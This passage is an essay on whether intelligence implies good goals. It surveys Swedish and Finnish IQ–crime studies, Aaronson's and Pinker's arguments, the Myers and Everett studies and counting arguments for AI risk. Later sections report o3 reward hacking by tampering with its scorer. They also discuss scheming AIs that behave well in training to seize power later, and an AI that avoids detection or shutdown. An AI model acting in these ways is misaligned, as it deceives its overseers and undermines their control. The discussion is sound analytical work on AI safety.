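Much of the best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where the armed forces tested most young men and the courts kept thorough records. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. At about 18, the men took a test of general cognitive ability scored in nine bands, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so one band equals about 7.5 IQ points. The researchers looked for convictions for violent crime up to 2009, including assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide but not sexual offences.

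Among the full brothers in the study, men with a violent conviction scored 3.9 on average and men without one scored 5.2, a gap of about 10 IQ points.

The researchers measured the link using probit regression. This method treats each man as having a hidden tendency towards violent crime, which varies along a bell curve, and assumes that he gets a conviction if the tendency passes a fixed threshold. The coefficient was −0.19, meaning that each extra band of ability goes with a tendency 0.19 standard deviations lower. The chance that a man with score *s* has a conviction is then

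P(conviction | *s*) = Φ(*a* − 0.19 × *s*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and *a* is a constant that sets the overall rate.

It is possible to turn this coefficient into approximate conviction rates. Among full brothers, 6.6% had a violent conviction, and scores averaged about 5.1 with a standard deviation of about 1.9. If the scores follow a bell curve, the overall rate is

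Φ((*a* − 0.19 × 5.1) / √(1 + 0.19² × 1.9²)) = 0.066

which makes *a* about −0.63. Putting individual scores into the first formula gives these rates:

| Ability band | Roughly equivalent IQ | Estimated share with a violent conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 70 | 21% |
| 3 | 85 | 12% |
| 5 | 100 | 6% |
| 7 | 115 | 2.5% |
| 9 (highest) | 130 | 1% |

These figures are approximations from a fitted curve, not counts of convicted men. Frisell and colleagues note that the curve slightly overestimates the rates at both ends of the scale. Even so, men in the lowest band were roughly twenty times as likely as men in the highest to have a violent conviction, though about four in five men in the lowest band had none.

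### How much of the link comes from the family

Some of this difference might come from the men's homes. Neglectful or violent parents could raise sons who do badly on tests and also get into fights, even if neither problem causes the other. The coefficient only changed from −0.19 to −0.18 after adjusting for family income, living with a single mother and the size of the home town. But these are crude measures of a childhood, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers with each other.

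The coefficient was −0.16 between half-brothers who grew up apart, −0.13 between half-brothers who grew up together, and only −0.10 between full brothers. The more background two brothers shared, the less a difference in ability predicted a difference in criminal convictions.

Across the whole population, the estimated conviction rate is 12% for men in band 3 and 2.5% for men in band 7. If we use the full-brother coefficient and keep the middle band's rate the same, those rates would be about 8% and 4%.

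Random error in the test causes part of the fall. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so comparing them removes many real differences in ability but leaves the error in place, which weakens any link. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, given how reliable the test probably was, the coefficient between full brothers would be between −0.17 and −0.14 if family background played no part. It was −0.10, so something brothers share must explain part of the original link. They still conclude that childhood environment does not explain most of it.

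Comparing brothers doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence either. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so one of them might inherit both a lower test score and a quicker temper. PsyPost's *Sons' intelligence linked to fathers' criminal history* (2014) describes a study of more than a million Swedish men in which the sons of men with criminal records tended to score lower. The researchers attributed this to genes that father and son share rather than to the father's behaviour. Upbringing is also related to test scores. The University of Southern Denmark's *Childhood adversity is linked to cognitive ability* (2026) describes a study of more than 360,000 young Danish men in which those who had grown up with severe and lasting hardship, such as poverty or illness in the family, had lower average scores.

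Delinquent boys might also do badly on IQ tests because they don't try. *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* (Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber, 1993) tested this on 13-year-old boys. It found that low IQ was still linked to delinquency after adjusting for race, class and how hard the boys seemed to be trying. The researchers thought their findings fitted best with low IQ leading to delinquency rather than the reverse.

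### Whether the link holds at every level of ability

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2015) compared nine measures of offending from official records with scores on tests of verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning for Finnish men born in 1987. Crime fell fairly steadily as ability rose, except at the very bottom and very top of the scale.

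*Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015) gives more of the study's results. Among the 21,513 men studied, those in the lowest three of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by the age of 21 as those in the top three. Men in the second-lowest band offended most, and crime rose slightly at the very top. To explain why the lowest band offended less than the one above it, Thompson suggests that some of the least able men may have carers who keep an eye on them. A commenter on his post pointed out that the Finnish army exempts many of the least able men or sends them home before they take the test, which may also explain the difference.

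Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, found a clearer curve in American data, with less offending at both low and high IQs. They also warned that statistical adjustment may be unable to separate IQ from social class. For instance, if few people with very high scores grew up poor, there is hardly anyone to compare with the many poor people who have low scores.

Recent reviews support the general pattern but suggest that the link is modest. Dolan (2026), in *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*, reports on a review by three Spanish researchers of 131 studies, covering 33,118 people. The correlations between IQ and aggressive behaviour ranged from −0.09 to −0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so even the strongest of these accounts for only 4% of the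 differences in aggression. This is compatible with the large gap in the Swedish figures, which compare the two ends of the scale, where few people are.

Hutten and colleagues combined 101 studies and found that offenders scored 0.44 standard deviations lower on cognitive tests than people who had not offended. But the gap largely vanished when they compared offenders with non-offenders who had clinical problems. Offenders' lower scores may therefore partly reflect difficulties that many of them share with that group.

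### People with exceptionally high IQs

A nine-band scale reveals little about the most intelligent people, because it puts someone with an IQ of 130 in the same band as someone with an IQ of 160. In *Criminal Genius*, the criminologist James Oleson tried to fill this gap by asking people about their own crimes. His questionnaire covered 72 offences, from abusing work privileges to homicide. He compared 465 people whose average IQ was 148.7 with 756 others whose average was 115.4.

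According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, the high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences, including trespassing and copyright infringement, but also arson, fraud and kidnapping. The group had significantly fewer convictions per reported offence. Some of Oleson's interviewees said that ordinary rules were good for the public, but that their own judgement of right and wrong was as good or better.

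We can't conclude much about highly intelligent people in general from these results. Most of the group belonged to a society that admits only people with extremely high IQs, and people who choose to join one may be unusual in other ways. Oleson also recruited some prisoners, and he estimated some IQ scores from evidence such as a person's education or job. His high-IQ group answered in 1997 and the comparison group in 2004. Nobody could check most of the answers, including one man's claim to have committed more than a dozen unsolved murders. Oleson regards the findings as preliminary.

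In a comment on the publisher's page for Oleson's book, the criminologist Travis Hirschi accepts that intelligence seems to protect less against offending at the extreme top of the range. He attributes this more to the group's distance from ordinary people than to intelligence. This explanation is uncertain too, because other researchers have found nothing unusual about gifted people's social skills. Schwartz told Quartz that the crime rate in his highest band, though slightly raised, was still "much, much lower" than the rate among people with very low scores.

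### Why cleverer people have fewer convictions

Clever offenders may be better at not getting caught. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found that Americans with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest for crimes they had committed. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of the link they found, since less able offenders may be easier to identify and do worse under questioning.

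Differences in who gets caught don't seem to explain all of the link between lower IQ and crime. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, compared 13-year-olds who had a police record for delinquency, those who had been delinquent without getting a record, and those who had not been delinquent. The two delinquent groups had similar average IQs, and both scored lower than the third. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence and Crime* describes a study of 257 Californian high school students in which IQ correlated at −0.08 with the minor offences they admitted to and −0.16 with the serious ones. In another study it covers, which used official records, the correlations were between about −0.20 and −0.25. Studies of different people are hard to compare, but we would expect these figures if cleverer people both commit fewer crimes and get caught less often.

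Self-control probably matters as well. The Spanish review found that low IQ is associated mainly with reactive violence, an outburst in response to frustration or a threat, rather than planned violence. Griffith, Nowalis and Monroe-Gulick combined 37 studies of executive functioning, the set of mental skills that includes resisting impulses and switching between tasks. People who had been through the justice system scored 0.55 standard deviations lower than others, although the gap varied widely between studies.

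Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, adds foresight and opportunity to the list. Someone who can vividly foresee a prison sentence has more reason to walk away from a robbery, and someone with a good job needs the money less. He writes that crime is often a crude way to solve a problem that clever people can solve by other means.

### From crime statistics to the orthogonality thesis

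People who argue against the thesis usually start from the fact that smarter people commit fewer crimes. They conclude that intelligence leads to good goals, so a superintelligence would have very good ones and the thesis must be false.

If the thesis is a claim about what is possible, a correlation can't refute it. Scales like the Swedish one put about 4% of people in the top band, which would be about 9,500 of the 238,390 full brothers. At a rate of 1%, roughly 90 of them had a conviction for violence. By the same estimate, about one in six of the convicted brothers scored above the middle band. So violence occurs at every level of ability, though not often at the highest.

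People who commit fewer crimes don't necessarily have better goals either, because a conviction is evidence of what someone did, not of what they ultimately wanted. Suppose two men care only about money. One can earn £200 a day, and the other can earn £60. Either could instead spend the day stealing goods worth £150, but each counts the risk of punishment as a loss of £50, so stealing is worth £100 to him. The man who can earn only £60 will steal, and the other will go to work. A criminologist would record one thief and one honest worker, though both men have the same goal.

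Suppose the better-paid man's employer puts him in charge of the accounts. He could take £5,000 and counts the risk of punishment as a loss of £1,000, so he takes the money. If intelligence gave people better goals, cleverer people should also commit fewer of the crimes that pay well and are hard to detect. Oleson's survey is weak evidence against this. The share of respondents who admitted to any white-collar crime rose by about three percentage points for each ten-point increase in IQ. But his list of white-collar crimes included copying copyrighted material, and cleverer people may have had more chances to commit the others.

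Impulsive violence is even weaker evidence of a person's final goals. A man who punches a stranger for spilling his drink may want the same things from life as his neighbours and bitterly regret the punch an hour later. If a cleverer man in the same pub keeps his temper, the two may differ in self-control rather than in what they care about. Psychopathy, a personality type marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, is a closer measure of whether someone cares about other people. Studies have found only a small average link between psychopathy and intelligence, and their results often differ.

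Everyone in these studies is also human, and human minds are a small, similar group among all possible minds. Nearly all people dislike pain, feel some sympathy and want others to think well of them, and nearly all were raised by adults who tried to teach them how to behave. Intelligence may help a person act on motives like these. For example, a teenager who can foresee how frightened a shopkeeper will be may decide not to rob the shop. But foreseeing the fear deters him only because he already dislikes frightening people. An agent without that dislike could foresee the fear just as well and use it to plan the robbery.

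The brother comparisons show that part of the link between ability and violence comes from something brothers share, perhaps the quality of their parents' care. If a loving home both raises test scores and discourages violence, more intelligent people will be less violent even if intelligence itself has no effect on violence. A computer has no childhood home, so this part of the link gives no reason to expect a more intelligent computer to be gentler.

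### Why the trend can't simply continue upwards

The probit formula and the line Oleson fitted to white-collar crime give meaningless results for an IQ of 300, because IQ scores rank people against other people and no data exist anywhere near that level. An IQ of 300 would correspond to a score of about 32 on the Swedish scale, and the probit formula then gives a chance of roughly 1 in 70 billion of a violent conviction. Oleson's line passes 100% at an IQ of around 270, which would mean that more than 100% of people with an IQ of 300 commit white-collar crimes.

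Extending a trend far beyond the data requires some account of what produces it and a reason to think that the cause will still operate. The likely causes of the link between intelligence and crime give little reason to expect good goals in a superintelligence:

- Better self-control would help a paperclip maximiser stick to its plans.
- Better foresight would help it avoid plans that get it caught, or shut down, before it has made many paperclips.
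- Better opportunities keep people honest when lawful work pays more than crime. A superintelligence might find that cooperating pays while people can still punish it, and stop cooperating when they can't.
- Better skill at avoiding detection would make its misconduct harder to notice.

One possible cause of the lower crime rate among more intelligent people would carry over to a superintelligence. If intelligence let people see that harming others is wrong, and seeing this moved them to stop, a superintelligence might see it even more clearly. But this is the moral realist's argument again, and crime statistics can't settle it, because more intelligent people would also commit fewer crimes if they merely had better jobs and calmer tempers.

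### The rocket analogy and the best reply

The statistics do count against the no-correlation claim, that you can learn nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The evidence is indirect because it concerns conduct rather than goals, but some of the difference in conduct probably reflects a difference in what people care about. Anyone who says that intelligence and goals are unrelated in general should be able to explain why they seem related in people.

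In an online discussion of the thesis, one commenter complained that people who worry about AI had not engaged with this research. Another replied with an analogy to rockets. Big rockets like the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, blow up less often than the small ones start-ups build, and the very small rockets used in war blow up all the time. The commenter argued that it would still be foolish to hastily build a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V and trust it to be safe because of its size.

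The first commenter answered that big rockets are safer because engineers spend more on testing them, since an explosion would cost more. Nobody tests clever brains more carefully than other brains, so the analogy doesn't explain why cleverer people behave better.

That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify the prediction about AI. Once we know that testing makes big rockets safe, we know to ask whether anyone has tested the giant one. Similarly, researchers have several plausible explanations for the link in people, including self-control, opportunity and family background, though they can't yet say how much each contributes. Most of these would not make an AI's goals better. The rocket analogy is a good warning against extending a trend without knowing its cause, but it isn't independent evidence that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

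Intelligence and decency tend to go together in humans, the only species in which anyone has measured both. Someone with no prior view on whether the two are linked should therefore become slightly more inclined to expect the same elsewhere. The change should be small because people share a biology and have similar upbringings, so thousands of them are in some ways more like one observation than thousands.

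### What clever criminals prove

People who accept the thesis can misuse crime in the opposite way, by citing brilliant criminals as proof that a superintelligent AI will be dangerous. A brilliant poisoner refutes the claim that intelligence *always* makes a person good, but she doesn't show that clever people are usually dangerous. Judging by the Swedish figures, serious violence seems to be rare among them. Her case is even weaker evidence about AI systems, which have different origins and don't share her financial motive.

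Criminals are also poor examples of agents with strange final goals. Most want what other people want, such as money, revenge, excitement or respect, and differ mainly in what they will do to get it. A clever fraudster who wants to give his children a comfortable life may have much the same final goals as the people he cheats. This suggests that a low crime rate among clever people and a crime by one of them are both weak evidence about whether their final goals are good.

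Oleson's survey seems to show crime rising with intelligence at the top of the human range. Even if a better study confirmed this, the cause might be loneliness, boredom or confidence about not getting caught. Those causes would need the same scrutiny as the ones that make crime fall as intelligence rises lower down the scale, and there is no obvious reason why an AI would share them.

### Aaronson's argument from education

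The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a more thoughtful version of the argument from human beings in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote while working at OpenAI. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that when a person's intelligence and goals are so unrelated, something has usually had to separate them. He therefore rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

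Aaronson's joking name for his view describes human beings rather well. In statistics, a correlation can be drawn as an angle whose cosine equals the correlation, so two uncorrelated quantities are 90 degrees apart. The strongest correlation between intelligence and peaceful behaviour in the Spanish review, 0.2, corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees.

Aaronson's main argument concerns education. If the practical version were true, he says, learning would only make people better at getting what they already want. We should then want to educate those who share our values and keep everyone else ignorant. He admits that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. But he thinks education has on the whole improved people's goals as well as their abilities, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate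 women. He therefore concludes that the practical version is false.

This is a good argument against the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in people. It is much weaker against the claim that AI systems have a substantial chance of having bad goals, which presumably matters most in practice. Someone could accept that claim and still believe that education is good for children.

Education also does much more than make people intelligent. It corrects false beliefs, such as a slave owner's belief that the people he owns hardly feel pain, and some of his aims may depend on those beliefs. It introduces pupils to the lives of strangers through novels and history. Teachers also try to make children kind and fair, and they can build on sympathy the children already have. A school that praised cruelty for twelve years might produce pupils who were just as intelligent but much less kind.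 If education improves people's goals, the reason may be what it teaches and whom it teaches, rather than any general effect of intelligence.

How much education improves people's goals is also an open question. In the comments on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, one reader was surprised that academics thought college made students more ethical, and suggested testing it. The end of slavery is hard to use as evidence because wealth, religion, political movements and war changed over the same period as schooling. A more useful test would compare how similar people with different amounts of education treat others when nobody is watching.

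Aaronson also calls the Second World War a huge test of the thesis. He argues that the Allies had most of the best scientists and clear-thinking philosophers, while the Nazi professors were mostly second-rate, with exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. He believes the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. There is some truth in this, but many of those scientists were Jews who had to flee the Nazis, so their choice of side is poor evidence that intelligence had improved their goals. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, whose scientists were excellent.

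Aaronson finds it odd to imagine an AI that learns all of human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is "trivial". It may well take some effort to produce a person who is intelligent but not decent, since most children begin with the capacity for both. Producing an AI like that would take the same effort only if the process that made it intelligent also made it somewhat decent.

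## Why people expect smarter machines to be more moral

Many people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. This is partly sensible, because acting morally takes some intelligence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett use the example of kicking a dog. To see what is wrong with it, someone has to know that a hard kick hurts, predict that the dog won't want it, and recognise that most people would condemn it. But they could know all this and kick the dog anyway, unless they also wanted to avoid hurting it.

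Moral competence is the ability to understand, predict and explain moral judgements. Moral motivation is caring about acting morally. A con artist who cheats pensioners lacks moral motivation, but he may have a lot of moral competence, since he has to know what his victims consider honest in order to seem honest.

Some writers use "moral competence" more broadly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses it for the capacity to give morally acceptable answers for the right reasons, not just to give them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the term includes motivation and concern for others, current language models don't have it. In Myers and Everett's narrower sense, a system could be highly competent without caring about anyone.

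### The argument that a clever machine would do what we meant

Suppose someone tells a powerful AI to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls stories like this "self-refuting". He argues that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would not make such an elementary mistake about what people wanted, because working out what a speaker means is part of being intelligent.

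This argument has two steps. The first, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what we meant, is very plausible. The second, that it would therefore do what we meant, follows only if it wants to. Pinker himself gives a reason to doubt the second step: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He is arguing against people who assume that a clever machine would want to dominate us, but the point counts equally against assuming that it would want to help.

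People can understand a purpose without adopting it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett quotes a 2017 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that uses contraception as an example. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only because it leads to children, and still use contraceptives. The comparison is imperfect because developers can test an AI and correct it, whereas evolution can't notice the problem and retrain us.

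In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that a superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers protested that they had never wanted a dopamine drip, it should treat the protest as evidence of an error. Loosemore thinks that an AI that ignored the protest would be contradicting what it knew about its fallibility, and that it would probably notice this and redesign itself to be safer.

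Loosemore is right if the AI's goal is to do what the programmers meant. Its plan would then rest on a false belief about their wishes, and their protest would be good evidence against that belief. But suppose the programmers gave the AI the goal of raising dopamine levels because they mistakenly thought this was the same as making people happy. The AI could agree that they had made a mistake and hated the result, without having made a mistake itself, since the drip does raise dopamine levels.

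Designers could add a part that checks each plan with people, as Loosemore suggests, but that part would also need the right aim. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a wish-granting machine with a button that users can press if they regret their wish. The machine steers away from any future in which someone presses the button. When an unhappy user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it.

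Pinker also doubts that people capable of building such an AI would hand it control of the world without testing it. This is a better reason for optimism, but it depends on the developers' caution rather than the AI's intelligence.

### Understanding in current language models

Evidence from current models supports the first step of the argument well. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should make. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the open-ended answers of three leading models scored about 68% to 72% against these checklists. Checklists written by the models themselves covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. Another AI did the marking, and listing relevant points doesn't show that a model can weigh them well. Checklists from four much smaller models also covered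 81% to 86%, so a model apparently doesn't need to be very capable to identify what is morally relevant.

The second step can fail, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer inside the scoring system and stopped it from measuring the real running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

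METR found this kind of cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one particular task. In some cases, o3 judged afterwards that its shortcut was what the user wanted. According to METR, o3 cheated because training rewards high scores and cheating is an effective way to get them. The case shows that a model can identify the user's intention and act against it, but it doesn't establish what o3 ultimately wanted, if it wanted anything.

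Barnett argued in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 understood ordinary requests and generally carried them out as intended, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should therefore think it is easier to specify human values than they used to believe. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to be able to predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part was shaping what it preferred. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and neither of them argued that understanding alone makes a system obedient.

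### The experiments with Tom and OmegaAI

Myers and Everett ran nine studies, with 3,895 participants in total, to find out whether people infer morality from intelligence. They registered their plans before collecting the data. Four of the studies were pilots about AI alone, in which people read experts' forecasts of highly or less intelligent AI, or about an AI whose abilities suddenly improved. In all four, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral. One pilot illustrated intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research, which may have made the AI sound benevolent, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

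The five main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In Study 1a, 695 people each read that experts had tested one of the two and found that character "extremely high" or "very low" in either intelligence or morality. They then rated the character from 1 to 7. People gave higher morality ratings to the highly intelligent characters and higher intelligence ratings to the highly moral ones.

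In Study 1b, 739 participants first rated a character who was very low in intelligence or morality, then read about a breakthrough that suddenly and greatly increased that trait. In the intelligence version, a pill made Tom superhumanly clever, and an advance in machine learning made OmegaAI much more intelligent. Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

In everyday speech "intelligent" can suggest wisdom, which might explain these results. For Studies 2a and 2b, Myers and Everett therefore told people to think only of the character's ability to achieve "whatever goal" he or it was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They also asked separately about competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions) and motivation (concern about harm, wanting to help, and fairness).

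In Study 2a, 353 people read about a character who was either good or bad at achieving goals, and they expected the capable one to have more of both moral traits. In Study 2b, 362 people rated a character before and after a sudden increase in this ability. The coefficients that Myers and Everett report imply these average changes on the seven-point scale:

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
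|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.41 | +2.51 |
| Moral motivation | +0.84 | +1.75 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.19 | +2.04 |
| Danger | +0.54 | −0.38 |

People expected greater capability to improve Tom's and OmegaAI's moral understanding by about the same amount. They expected moral motivation to improve less, but twice as much for OmegaAI as for Tom. Myers and Everett also report each effect size as *d*, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. For moral motivation, *d* was 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of people raised their rating of OmegaAI's motivation and about 71% raised Tom's.

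The 365 participants in Study 3 were asked directly how the breakthrough had affected each trait. They answered on a slider from −50 (a drastic reduction) to 50 (a drastic increase), with 0 for no change. On average, they said that greater intelligence would increase moral motivation (*d* = 0.92 for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom). But this time they expected about the same change in Tom as in OmegaAI, so it isn't clear that people make this inference more readily about machines.

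### Trust and danger

People generally trusted the more intelligent AI more. In Study 2b, trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed. In Study 3, moral motivation mattered more than competence, and people who expected motivation to increase more also tended to expect a bigger increase in trustworthiness.

Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies, less dangerous in two, and had no clear effect in the other three. The decrease in perceived danger in Study 2b was small (*d* = −0.17), and Myers and Everett describe the evidence for it as weak. In Study 3, people expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

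These two answers are compatible. A skilled surgeon is more trustworthy than a clumsy one but could also do more harm if he wanted to. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence makes an AI seem more capable of causing harm but less inclined to, and that the two effects partly cancel. They worry that people will underestimate the risks of AI as a result. The studies only partly support this worry, because participants often did see a more intelligent AI as more dangerous.

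### How much the ratings show

Some of the results might be explained by a halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others too, as when people take a handsome stranger to be honest. Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo effect can't be the whole explanation, because intelligence raised perceived competence more than perceived motivation and often affected Tom and OmegaAI differently. The increase in perceived danger is also hard to explain with a halo effect. A sharper test would be to ask people about a good quality with no obvious connection to intelligence or morality, such as patience with bad weather.

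The low starting point in Study 2b raises another difficulty. An AI with very low intelligence may have no concept of harm, and so can't care about avoiding it. Tom, even at low intelligence, is still a person who presumably has some feeling for others. People might reasonably give OmegaAI a very low score at first and a higher one once it can have moral concerns at all, which could explain why its score rose more than Tom's. Two of the pilots partly address this, since they started with an AI comparable to existing models and still found an increase, but they measured overall morality rather than motivation.

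The fairness question also mixes motivation with ability. It mentions being "unbiased and impartial", and a more capable system might just make fewer biased errors. The instructions in Study 1a asked people what they expected "given" the character's intelligence, and this wording may have encouraged them to use intelligence in their answers even if they thought it was weak evidence.

All the main studies recruited people in the UK online and asked them about imaginary characters. People might behave differently when they rely on a real AI, and people in other countries might give different answers. Myers and Everett also cite earlier research that seems to conflict with these results, in which people associated immorality with superhuman intelligence gained through brain implants and similar technology.

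Even if the ratings are accurate, they show only what people expect of a clever AI, not that people reject the possibility claim. Myers and Everett describe the thesis inconsistently. They correctly say that it is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and morality, but they also say that an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals. Their participants' expectations contradict only the second statement, which is the no-correlation claim.

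### When the inference is reasonable

Someone who knows how companies make AI can reasonably expect a more capable model to behave better. Developers put a lot of work into making their models behave well, often by having people rate a model's answers and then training it to give more of the kind they prefer. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements, and they attribute this largely to such work.

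Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 90% of highly capable models have had thorough safety training, but only 50% of weaker ones have. Suppose too that 95% of models with this training behave well and 40% of those without it do, however capable they are. The shares that behave well are then:

Highly capable: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

Weaker: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%

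Someone who knew only that a model was highly capable would be right to expect better behaviour from it than from a less capable one. But if they learned that its developer had skipped safety training, they should lower their estimate of the chance that it behaves well from 89.5% to 40%. The model's capability was evidence of good behaviour only because it suggested that the model had been through safety training.

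Intelligence can probably help moral training work. A model that already understands what people mean by "cruel" should be easier to train to avoid cruelty. But the same understanding would make it easier to train a model to be cruel, so the result still depends on what the developers aim for and how well their methods work.

In Myers and Everett's stories about a sudden increase, only the AI's intelligence improves. Participants may have assumed that its developers would also make sure it behaved well, but the stories gave them no particular reason to. That assumption would be risky for a real model that a company had rushed out to beat a competitor, or one whose users had removed its safety training.

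Myers and Everett also think that current training produces behaviour people approve of, not real concern for their welfare, so people may credit AI with more moral motivation than it has, even when it behaves well. A commenter on Barnett's essay asks how anyone could know this about a particular model. Whatever the answer, people who credit intelligence for the good behaviour of today's AI systems may see less need for safety training, and future systems could then behave worse.

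## From all possible minds to the systems that training produces

Some people expect an advanced AI to be dangerous because it could have so many different goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence could want to cure diseases, count sand or do any of an enormous number of other things. They argue that very few of these goals are compatible with human survival, so the AI's goal will probably be bad for us.

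In a counting argument, someone infers that an outcome is likely because most possibilities in some set lead to it. People often use this kind of argument to move from the possibility claim, that dangerous minds could exist, to the likelihood claim, that the AI systems we build have a substantial chance of having bad goals.

### What the counting argument assumes

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes a simple version of the counting argument that Yudkowsky gave in 2013. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we found worthwhile with the galaxy, because such a function would be unlikely to favour a diverse civilisation full of interesting lives. That is probably true, but no developer plans to generate a utility function at random.

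The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a narrower version in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later and use it for some other purpose. It could have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training would help with nearly all of them, while an AI that does well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

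Every version needs a probability measure, which is a rule that gives each possible goal a probability so that they all add up to 1. If μ(*g*) is the probability that an AI ends up with goal *g*, then

P(bad goal) = Σ μ(*g*), added up over all the bad goals

Counting the bad goals gives the right answer only if μ is the same for every goal, which is impossible on an infinite list of goals. The probabilities must add up to one, but they would add up to infinity if every goal had the same positive probability, and to zero if every goal had probability zero. Anyone who reasons about all possible goals therefore has to give some more weight than others, and the forecast depends on those weights.

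A common choice is to favour simple goals by halving a goal's weight for each extra bit in its description. This may favour paperclips over human happiness, which seems to need a much longer description. But the length of a description depends on the language used. If an AI has learned a single concept for "what these people would approve of", a goal that uses this concept could have a very short description in the AI's own terms.

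### One set of goals and two opposite forecasts

Suppose an AI looks after ten villages. It wants the people of each village either to thrive or to starve, so it could have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 goals. Its developers watch it run five of the villages and adjust it until it treats all five well. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible goals, which differ only over the five untested villages, and only one of them is good for everyone.

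| How likely each remaining goal is | Chance that the AI wants all ten villages to thrive |
|---|---|
| All 32 goals are equally likely | 1/32 = 3% |
| The AI has a 99% chance of treating each untested village like the tested ones | 0.99⁵ = 95% |

Both measures use the same 32 goals. Under the first, somebody will almost certainly starve, because each untested village is a coin toss. Under the second, everyone will probably be fine, because what the AI learned in five villages usually carries over to the others.

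Which measure is closer to the truth depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The developers could learn about this bias by training many such AIs and sending them to new villages, but not by counting goals.

The forum essay *counting arguments in ai safety* compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the edge. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how it is drawn. It is 1/3 if they join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick a random point inside the circle and make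 it the chord's midpoint. The phrase "a random goal" is just as incomplete without a method for choosing the goal.

### The comparison with overfitting

The best-known attack on the counting argument is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope. It uses the same reasoning to reach the plainly false conclusion that we should expect nearly every neural network to overfit, which means learning its training examples by heart and then failing on new ones. The argument is that a network that generalises well has to behave in a fairly specific way on new examples, whereas an overfitted one can do almost anything, so there are far more ways to overfit.

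Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to answer all the sums it had not seen is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

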